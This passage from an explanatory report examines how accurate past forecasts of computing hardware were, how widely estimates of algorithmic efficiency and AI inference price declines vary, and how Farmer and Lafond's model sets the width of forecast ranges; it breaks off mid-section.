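Even for clock speed, whether the forecasts held depends on which clock is meant. The forecasts that failed were for the local clock, which times signals that travel only a short way. Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, showed an industry roadmap table with forecasts for the across-chip clock of 2.0 GHz in 2004 and 2.7 GHz in 2008. Processors ran at about 3 GHz in both years, so those forecasts were slightly too pessimistic.

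### The exascale study of 2008

An exascale computer performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times as many as a petascale one. Watson (2011), in *Challenges of Exascale Computing*, dates the earlier thousandfold steps to 1985, 1997 and 2008, 11 or 12 years apart. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA asked a group of experts whether an exascale machine could be built by 2015, a schedule that IEEE Spectrum (2011) described as half the time the previous step had taken. According to Kogge (2009), who led the group, the question was also whether the machine could run on 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks.

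In September 2008, the group called existing trends "insufficient" for reaching exascale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. The group was right. In May 2022, 14 years after the first petascale machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. Watson's hope of "around 2020" was two years too early.

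Estimates of the power an exascale machine would need varied widely. *Exascale Research* (2011) reports that the group's design for 2015 would have drawn nearly 70 megawatts, and that Kogge's later, more detailed analysis gave more than 400. A presentation from NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, lists a Department of Energy estimate of 130. Nobody built an exascale machine in 2015, but the fastest computer that year, China's Tianhe-2, performed 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 17.8 megawatts. Thirty such machines would have reached exascale and drawn about 530 megawatts, so Kogge's estimate was much closer than the other two.

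Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts, close to the original goal of 20. It performed 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. This was 119 times the efficiency of Roadrunner, the first petascale machine, a gain of 41% a year. The government and its suppliers had worked towards 20 megawatts for over a decade, and could wait to build until the chips were efficient enough. Because they were working to a target, and reached it late, Frontier's power draw is weak evidence of anyone's ability to forecast it.

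The group's model of energy use is better evidence. Its optimistic version assumed that a future machine's memory and network would use no more power as its processors got faster, while its pessimistic version assumed that memory and network power would grow in proportion to processor speed. When Kogge and Resnick checked the model five years later, the energy per operation of real supercomputers up to 2012 lay between the two versions' predictions. The model was less accurate on total speed, because some buyers installed fewer racks than it assumed. Budgets affected total speed more than efficiency, which depended mostly on technology.

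The 2008 study also left out the kind of machine that eventually succeeded. It projected two designs, one with powerful conventional processors and one with many slower ones. Frontier pairs conventional processors with graphics chips, a design that became important only after the study.

### Long trends and their breaks

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of computing back to manual calculation. He found that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, or 41 to 46 doublings. Progress was slow until about the Second World War and very fast after it, an upward break in the trend, unlike the downward one in clock speeds. A forecaster in 1935 who extended the trend of the previous fifty years would have missed nearly all of the later improvement.

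Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011) that computation per unit of electricity doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. In later work with Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD, Koomey found that gains in efficiency at full load had slowed after 2000, to a doubling about every 2.7 years. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2000 would have expected a ninefold gain in five years and an 83-fold gain in ten. At the slower rate, the actual gains were 3.6-fold and 13-fold, so the forecast would have been 2.5 times too high after five years and more than six times too high after ten.

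Koomey and Naffziger also proposed a measure that had kept improving at the old pace. "Typical-use" efficiency divides a computer's top performance by the electricity it uses over a year of normal use. Most computers sit idle most of the time, so engineers can improve this figure greatly by cutting the power that idle machines draw. The measure is sensible for a laptop owner, but full-load efficiency matters much more for a data centre whose AI chips are busy day and night.

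### Company targets

AMD measured its first public goal by typical-use efficiency. In 2014 it promised to make its laptop processors 25 times as efficient by 2020, and in 2020 it announced a gain of 31.7 times. That figure is the product of a roughly fivefold increase in speed and an 84% (more than sixfold) reduction in a typical user's electricity consumption. If the new chip drew as much power at full load as the old one, its full-load efficiency rose only about fivefold.

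AMD's next goal was to raise energy efficiency in AI training and scientific computing 30-fold between 2020 and 2025. In June 2025 it announced a 38-fold gain. That is about a doubling every year, while Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year for leading AI chips gives only a 5.4-fold gain over five years. The workload probably explains part of the gap. AMD measured how fast its chips multiply matrices, a task that suits them especially well, and divided that speed by the rated power of a server node. A real training run also spends time moving data between chips.

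The timing also helped AMD, which set the goal in September 2021, over a year after the start of its baseline year, and unveiled a new generation of accelerators less than six weeks later. By mid-2022 it was reporting a gain of 6.8 times. When it chose the 30-fold target, AMD must have known much about these gains that an outside forecaster could not.

AMD's current goal is a 20-fold efficiency gain between 2024 and 2030, this time for a whole rack of equipment. This measure is harder to inflate because a rack includes the memory and network connections. AMD says better software could bring the total gain to 100-fold, but only the 20-fold figure is a claim about hardware.

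In October 2021, Intel set a bolder goal of building a zettascale computer, one that runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s, by 2027. Raja Koduri, who then ran its graphics business, split the necessary increase into factors of 16 from chip design, 5 from manufacturing, 3 from moving data more efficiently and 2 from power and cooling. These multiply to 480, which would raise the planned 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s peak of a machine called Aurora to about 10²¹. But Aurora was late, and in 2024 it reached only 1.0 × 10¹⁸ in the Top500 test. The fastest machine in the November 2025 ranking reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so meeting Intel's goal would require another 550-fold increase in about two years.

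This forecast is almost certain to miss, but it would count as correct under a looser definition. In 2024 the cloud company Oracle advertised a cluster of 131,072 Nvidia chips with a peak of 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip. These chips reach that speed only in 4-bit arithmetic with the sparsity shortcut, whereas the Top500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic.

### Current rates for AI chips

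Epoch AI's two main estimates for AI hardware, which hold different things constant, are that price-performance rises 49% a year and energy efficiency rises 40% a year.

The price-performance estimate consistently uses purchase prices in constant dollars, but its mix of chips changes with what companies buy, so it rises when buyers switch from an old chip to a better one that was already on sale. The worked example compares the best chip on the market in each year, so it jumps when a new chip appears rather than when buyers adopt it. The estimate also covers only three years and one change of chip generation, so a forecaster who relies on it assumes that new generations will keep arriving at the same pace.

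The energy figure covers leading chips and does not account for their price. For the H100, it corresponds to peak 16-bit performance without sparsity, divided by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts. It excludes electricity for cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Even so, the rate is almost the same as the 41% a year between Roadrunner and Frontier, which was measured for whole machines using 64-bit arithmetic over 14 years. That agreement makes 40% more credible as a medium-term rate.

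Both rates are above the 32% a year that the worked example needs, but Epoch AI's older study of graphics chips found almost exactly that rate. Based on that longer record, the forecaster's minimum is close to a best guess. Only the recent rates are high enough that progress could fall short of them and still reach the minimum.

### Hits and misses

The table leaves out AMD's goal for 2030, which is still several years away.

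| Quantity | Made | Due | Stated value | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About five years** | | | | | |
| Transistors per area, from 1995 | 1994 | 2001 | 4× | 8× | Exceeded |
| Local clock | 2001 | 2006 | 5.6 GHz | About 3 GHz | Miss |
| Local clock | 2006 | 2012 | 20 GHz | About 3 GHz | Miss |
| Exascale on existing trends | 2008 | 2015 | Not feasible | First machine in 2022 | Hit |
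| Energy per operation | 2008 | 2012 | Between two scenarios | Between them | Hit |
| AMD laptop efficiency (target) | 2014 | 2020 | 25× | 31.7× | Met |
| AMD server efficiency (target) | 2021 | 2025 | 30× | 38× | Met |
| Intel zettascale (target) | 2021 | 2027 | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for the fastest machine in late 2025 | Very unlikely |
| **About ten years** | | | | | |
| Components per chip | 1965 | 1975 | 65,000 | Yearly doubling held | Hit, on a changed measure |
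| Components per chip | 1975 | 1985 | Several million | Over 2 million (memory), 275,000 (processor) | Mixed |
| Local clock | 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | About 3 GHz | Miss |
| Half-pitch | 2001 | 2010 | 45 nm | 40 nm | Hit |
| Half-pitch | 2001 | 2013 | 32 nm | 40 nm | Miss |
| Transistors per processor | 2001 | 2013 | 4.4 billion | 4.3 billion by about 2015 | Close |
| Exascale | 2011 | About 2020 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2022 | Two years late |

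A success rate calculated from these rows would be unreliable. People remember Moore's forecast because it held and the clock forecasts because they failed so badly. An even bolder forecast from the 1960s, by a Westinghouse engineer named Knowles, is now mentioned mainly in passing in histories such as *Moore on Moore*. Companies also publicise the goals they reach. The rows are not independent either, since all three clock misses have the same cause. The table can show how large misses get and what causes them, but estimating an error range would require a much larger and less selective set of forecasts.

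Accuracy depended more on what the planners forecast than on how far ahead they looked. The worst miss, the 20 GHz forecast, was for six years ahead, while several of the ten-year forecasts came close.

Broad measures kept up their growth after the break of 2004 much better than narrow ones. Kogge and Resnick calculated that the ten fastest supercomputers became about 1.8 times as fast each year both before and after it. Clock speed, which had driven much of the earlier growth, stopped rising. Designers made up for this by adding processor cores, and the number per chip, which had been constant, began to grow by about 30% a year. A forecast of total speed could therefore be right even if the forecaster didn't know whether faster clocks or more cores would provide it. But growth in broad measures can slow too. At 1.8 times a year, the field would have gone from petascale to exascale in under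 12 years, but it took 14.

The worked example falls in between. Price-performance is broad in one way, because a better design, a finer manufacturing process or a lower profit margin can each raise it. But the forecast counts only 16-bit arithmetic. If chipmakers put most of their effort into 8-bit or 4-bit formats, the forecast could fail even as AI computation became much cheaper.

After 2001, clock speed fell short of forecasts by a factor of 1.9 at five years and 3.8 at nine. If price-performance fell short of its recent trend by the same factors, it would improve about 3.9 times in five years instead of 7.3, and about 14 times in ten years instead of 54. Both gains would be just below the forecaster's thresholds of 4 and 16.

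## How fast AI software has become more efficient, and how uncertain the measurements are

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency because, unlike clock speed, it isn't listed on a manufacturer's datasheet. Their estimates of how much it improves each year for language models range from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 60, so a forecaster's base rate for software depends on which estimate they believe.

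### Algorithms before language models

The oldest measurements predate today's language models. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers logic solvers, chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning and machine learning. Grace found that the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps that add up to a fairly smooth curve.

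A much larger number comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan within limits such as budgets and machine hours. In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers reported an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, in which a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution about 1,000 times. Better algorithms sped it up about 43,000 times, which on average is a doubling every year.

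Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on a broad collection of problems in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). They found far smaller gains than Grötschel, whose figure rests on a single problem. Over two decades, algorithms for linear programming became about 9 times as fast, or 12% faster a year. For problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, the gain was about 50 times, or 22% a year. These averages understate progress because they leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish.

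To find out whether such examples are typical, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). Nearly half had hardly improved, while 14% had improved by far more than hardware. The share that had improved faster than hardware rose with the size of the problem, from 18% for inputs of a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. A newer algorithm's advantage often grows with the size of the problem, so people solving small problems gain little from it.

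*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, reported an influential measurement for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. They fixed the level of performance at the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation to match it, a gain of 72% a year. Forecasters later built on this rate, though it describes only one task and a level of accuracy that was seven years old by the end of the period.

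### Fitting a formula to past language models

Developers of language models have used more computation and better methods at the same time, so researchers have to separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues did so statistically in their 2024 study. They gathered 231 models and compared how well each predicted text with its date and scale. They then fitted formulas of this kind:

error = *E* + *A*/(*N*e^(*gt*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*ht*))^β

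*N* is the model's number of parameters (the numbers it learns), *D* is the amount of training text, and *t* is the date in years. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model became. With the factors e^(*gt*) and e^(*ht*), a newer model counts as having more parameters and more training text than it does.

Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If developers cut *N* by a factor of e^*g* and *D* by a factor of e^*h* each year, the error stays the same and the computation falls by a factor of e^(*g*+*h*). The study's central estimate is that the required computation halves every 8 months, which corresponds to *g* + *h* = 1.04, or an annual factor of 2.8. Its 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

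The estimated rate also depends on the start date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total gain from this study as about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. A gain of that size takes 9.6 years at 2.8 times a year, but spread over all 11 years it averages only 2.5 times a year. Over a ten-year forecast, the first rate gives a result almost four times larger than the second.

Anson Ho, who led the study, has since described serious weaknesses in it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he points out that the formula wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with better methods also tend to train larger models, the fit can attribute the effect of better methods to model size, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. After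 a recalculation with newer data, Ho's central estimate was still about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval had widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. Over five years, the ends of that interval give gains of about 8-fold and a billion-fold.

### Removing innovations one at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT tested the innovations directly by training small models with and without particular changes to the internal design or training procedure. They measured how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the gains together predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the oldest design, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient because the gains overlapped.

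The researchers then added estimates from other work for three innovations they had not tested:

- about 2 times for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text;
- about 3 times for better training data;
- about 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into pieces.

That brings the total to 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Most of the gap may come from scale. The oldest design in the experiments was an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Today's language models are mostly Transformers, a design from 2017 that can process a whole passage at once. The MIT researchers trained both at a range of sizes and subtracted the error that no model can remove. As training computation *C* increased, the remaining error fell faster for the Transformer, in proportion to *C*^−0.093, than for the LSTM, in proportion to *C*^−0.067.

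To match a Transformer trained with computation *C*, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which grows as *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in *C* multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of error, and 29 times as efficient at a lower level that takes the Transformer about 27 times as much computation to reach.

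A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing computation better between the size of the model and the amount of training text. An influential 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra computation into size. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, with each becoming roughly 3.2 times as large, and used this recipe for a model called Chinchilla. The two recipes give similar results for small models but diverge for very large ones.

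The MIT researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer with the 2020 recipe | 352 |
| From the 2020 recipe to the 2022 recipe | 3.7 |
| Innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360 |

A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year. A 22,000-fold gain is about 6.5 times as large, and better data, untested innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

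The extrapolation assumes the trend holds across five more powers of ten of compute than the experiments covered. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.75 to 2.6 times a year. They may also have missed settings that would let LSTMs scale better, since few people have tried to find them.

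Their result has already changed once. An Epoch AI article from February 2026 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP, based on the same research. The increase in compute from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP explains only about a factor of 2 in the difference, so revisions to the experiments or the fit probably explain the rest.

### Why scale and the reference method change the rate

When a method's advantage grows with computation, developers who train with different amounts of computation progress at different rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the total gain in software efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP was perhaps 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain over ten years from hardware that doubles in efficiency every two years. Only developers who enormously increased their training computation got gains in the thousands.

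Two correct measurements of algorithmic efficiency can give fast growth or none, depending on the reference method. Suppose developers find no new methods after today and train mixture-of-experts Transformers with more computation each year. Their algorithmic efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so growth by that measure would be 0% a year.

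A forecaster who extrapolates a rate measured against an old method also assumes that training computation will keep growing. The MIT researchers use a figure of 4.1-fold annual growth for notable models. If shortages of chips, electricity or money slowed that growth, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same pace.

Scale is probably only part of the explanation. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Developers now filter web text heavily and train models on text generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model.

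### Newer estimates for language models

Older studies had trouble with tests that soon became too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model has a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and the expected score depends on *C* − *D*. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. Because many models were scored on several of the tests, the scale can be used to compare an old model with a new one even if they were never given the same test.

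The researchers then related capability to training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* rises as methods improve. Estimates of *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. Methods and data stay the same within a family, so differences in capability should come from computation. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

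Because *k* divides the exponent, a modest error in *k* changes the estimate a great deal. Llama 2 alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times a year. Across the families, the rate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year. A second version of the method, which follows the models with the highest *b* at each date rather than the most capable ones, gives about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both versions take their slope from only twelve models by one company, and both assume that better methods help equally at every scale, which the MIT experiments contradict.

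Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it changed the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. A forecast that relies on the index should therefore state which version will be used to judge it.

A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and measure how fast the computation fell. When there are only a few models per level, one pair can produce an absurd rate by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

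MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also uses this approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A weighted average of the slopes at different levels gives about 60 times a year, while Epoch AI lists the median of MIRI's estimates as 16. Using the average instead of the median therefore makes the annual rate almost four times as high.

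Epoch AI's list also includes a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that efficiency grows threefold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and he warns that this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Basis | Times a year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula fitted to 231 models | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
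| The same, recalculated | Newer data | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 1.75–2.6 (one source of error) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| The same | Models with the best methods | 9 | 3–40 (across families) |
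| MIRI, 2025 | Slopes at fixed capability | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The experiments have the narrowest range, but only because it accounts for a single source of error. The estimates also cover different stages of training. The first study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later ones include some gains from post-training, which turns that model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason. Post-training now matters a great deal, but companies publish too little about the computation it uses for anyone to measure a reliable trend. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have improved them.

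Comparing two models suggests that the lower figures are at least possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year from how scores on that test rise with computation. "Several times a year" is about as precise a base rate as the evidence allows.

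### The price of a fixed capability

Prices are easier to observe than training computation, because companies publish them. They charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* (2025), the cheapest way to match GPT-4 Turbo's score on MMLU cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023. By July 2024 it cost $3.50, with Meta's largest Llama model, and in February 2025 it cost $0.18, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models. The price fell 83-fold in 15 months, including a roughly 19-fold fall in the last seven.

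Price per token can be misleading because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

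| Test | Annual fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | 1.6× |

The programming result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes price increases. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that token prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting all the tokens, studying a later period and including many more models.

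The statistical method can affect an estimate as much as the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports three estimates of the halving time for the same programming test. An ordinary regression gives 2.43 months, allowing for scatter in both variables gives 1.41, and reversing the regression gives 1.03. At those rates, costs fall by factors of 31, 365 and 3,200 a year, respectively.

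In the most recent estimate, from September 2026, Roodman and Bye found that prices fell by an average factor of 13 a year. The rate varied by task, from 7 to 10 on games and puzzles to 16 to 19 on mathematics. It also slowed with time. Prices fell by a factor of 75 a year when a level of performance was new, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. A study that includes more recent records will therefore report a faster average.

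The record behind the base rate is also short. The detailed data cover about three years, and Roodman and Bye have only coarser evidence for the period back to November 2021. Nobody has yet observed how the price of a fixed capability changes over ten years.

### Hardware, margins, software and smaller models

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones, which anyone may download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep their margins low. A faster fall among the other models then suggests shrinking margins. After removing the improvement in hardware, the researchers attributed what remained to software. Their figures multiply out as follows:

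| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Better software, including smaller models | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall in price a year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The researchers made an error in their hardware adjustment by assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.43. The Epoch AI source they cite, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, instead reports a 30% improvement, which is a factor of 1.3. Correcting this gives a software factor of about 3.6. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of a 49% hardware improvement each year gives about 3.1, so the conclusion of roughly 3 times a year still holds.

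A larger uncertainty is that peak speed may be a poor measure of how chips perform when running models rather than training them. Li's late-2026 comparison of useful and raw computing capacity implies that each unit of raw capacity did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If hardware had also outpaced its specifications by that much in 2024 and 2025, the software factor would fall from 3.2 to 1.8.

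Smaller models account for some of the software factor, but these data do not show how much. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so a model with a tenth as many needs about a tenth of the computation per token. If it writes three times as many tokens to reach the same answer, total computation falls by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 10. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most capable models by a year or less. Distillation helps small models stay this close.

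Profit margins may matter more than the comparison with open models suggests. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss. If companies cut prices by accepting larger losses, the price of a fixed capability falls without a gain in efficiency, and could rise again when investors want a return.

The software factor happens to match other well-known figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar halving times: 8 months from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, roughly 7½ months implied by *The Price of Progress*, and 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 8-month figure describes the computation needed to train a model, while the 7½-month figure describes the computation needed to run one.

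Although prices have fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the highest available score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured improvement over time was associated with higher spending per test run.

### Scoring a forecast about software

Suppose the invented forecaster also predicts that algorithmic efficiency in training language models will improve at least 100-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2031, which requires a gain of about 2.5 times a year. If progress continued at the rate from the MIT experiments, the gain would be 41-fold and the forecast would fail. The gain would be about 180-fold at the central rate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and almost 7,800-fold at the Rosetta Stone rate. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether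 the forecast came true if they measured progress over those five years differently.

The outcome of such a forecast is therefore a range. The forecaster can agree in advance that the forecast succeeds if a named study's whole 80% range lies above 100, fails if it lies entirely below 100, and otherwise gets no verdict. With ranges as wide as today's, no verdict would be the most common result. Giving partial credit instead would require a scoring rule that accepts uncertain outcomes.

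The range is much narrower if a forecast is judged by a specified experiment instead of a study. Someone could train a model with a fixed 2026 recipe and 10²¹ FLOP, then measure in 2031 how much computation the best published recipe needs to reach the same error on the same text. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, the first run would take about 700 chip-hours and cost $1,400, excluding the trial runs needed to tune it. But the result would apply only at that scale, and the largest training runs already use 100,000 times as much computation.

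A forecast about price can be precise at the scale users care about. In December 2031, anyone could run the cheapest model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond and read the cost from the bill. The rules would have to exclude free offers and short promotions, and deal with models that had seen the answers during training. Such a forecast would still cover only one test. If the rates that Roodman and Bye found for different tests continued for five years, prices would fall about 17,000-fold at the slow end and 2.5 million-fold at the fast end. The outcome of a forecast about "the price of AI" in general would therefore again be a range.

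## How wide a five-year or ten-year range should be

The invented forecaster's thresholds of 4 and 16 come from extending a doubling time of 2.5 years. Actual progress will differ from that trend, and a sound probability has to allow for how much. Epoch AI's older study of graphics chips gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years for the doubling time, which would mean a gain of 3.6 to 4.7 times in five years. But this interval, like the range for recent growth, describes only the past average, so a prediction interval has to be much wider.

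Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much wider a forecast's range should be over longer periods. They built a simple model of falling costs and tested it on the records of 53 technologies, including transistors and milk.

### A steady trend with random shocks

The model follows the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*. On this scale, a cost that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random one:

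*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change and is negative when costs fall. The shock, *n*ₜ, averages zero and has a standard deviation of *K*, the volatility. The same equation works for price-performance with the signs reversed, because halving the cost of computation doubles the amount a dollar buys.

Shocks accumulate in this model. Suppose a shortage leaves chips 20% more expensive than the trend implied. Someone who fits a straight line through the whole history expects the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the higher price and let it fall at the usual rate, so the 20% gap remains unless a later shock cancels it. They found that this version gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

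To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extend it from the latest cost. With a horizon of τ years, the variance of the forecast error is about

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a variance of *K*², so five years add 5*K*². Good and bad years partly cancel, so this part of the typical error grows only with the square root of the horizon.

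The second term, τ²/*m*, comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. An error in the yearly rate recurs every year, so this part of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, and its variance grows with the square of the horizon. A longer record shrinks this term but not the first.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, and may underestimate it if those changes happened to vary less than usual. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using a Student *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. With 15 yearly changes, an 80% range extends 1.345 standard errors each way, compared with 1.282 under a normal distribution. With five changes, it extends 1.533.

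### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past dates that use only earlier data. For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting point forward by a year and repeated the exercise, which produced 6,391 forecasts in total. Because many of these forecasts overlap, they also ran the procedure on artificial data with the same overlaps to see how much the results could vary by chance.

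The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A good match required positive autocorrelation, meaning that unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel less often. In the extended model, each year's shock is *v*ₜ + θ*v*ₜ₋₁, so a fraction θ of last year's surprise carries over into this year.

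A θ of 0.63 matched the hindcast errors, but Farmer and Lafond's estimates from each technology's own record averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to match them. They suspect that the records are too short to measure θ well. The higher figure may instead make up for something the model omits, such as a drift that changes over time. Either way, ranges that fit the hindcasts require the higher figure. Over long horizons, θ multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At 0.63 that is 1.9, which makes the range nearly 1.4 times as wide on a log scale as it would be with a θ of zero.

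The hindcasts also support using the longest comparable record available. The errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond raised *m* from 4 to 16, by about as much as they would have if each technology's drift and volatility had stayed constant.

The choice of technologies probably made the errors look somewhat too small. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stall. Well over half of the remaining 53 are chemicals, whose costs mostly fell by less than 12% a year.

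Computer hardware improved much faster:

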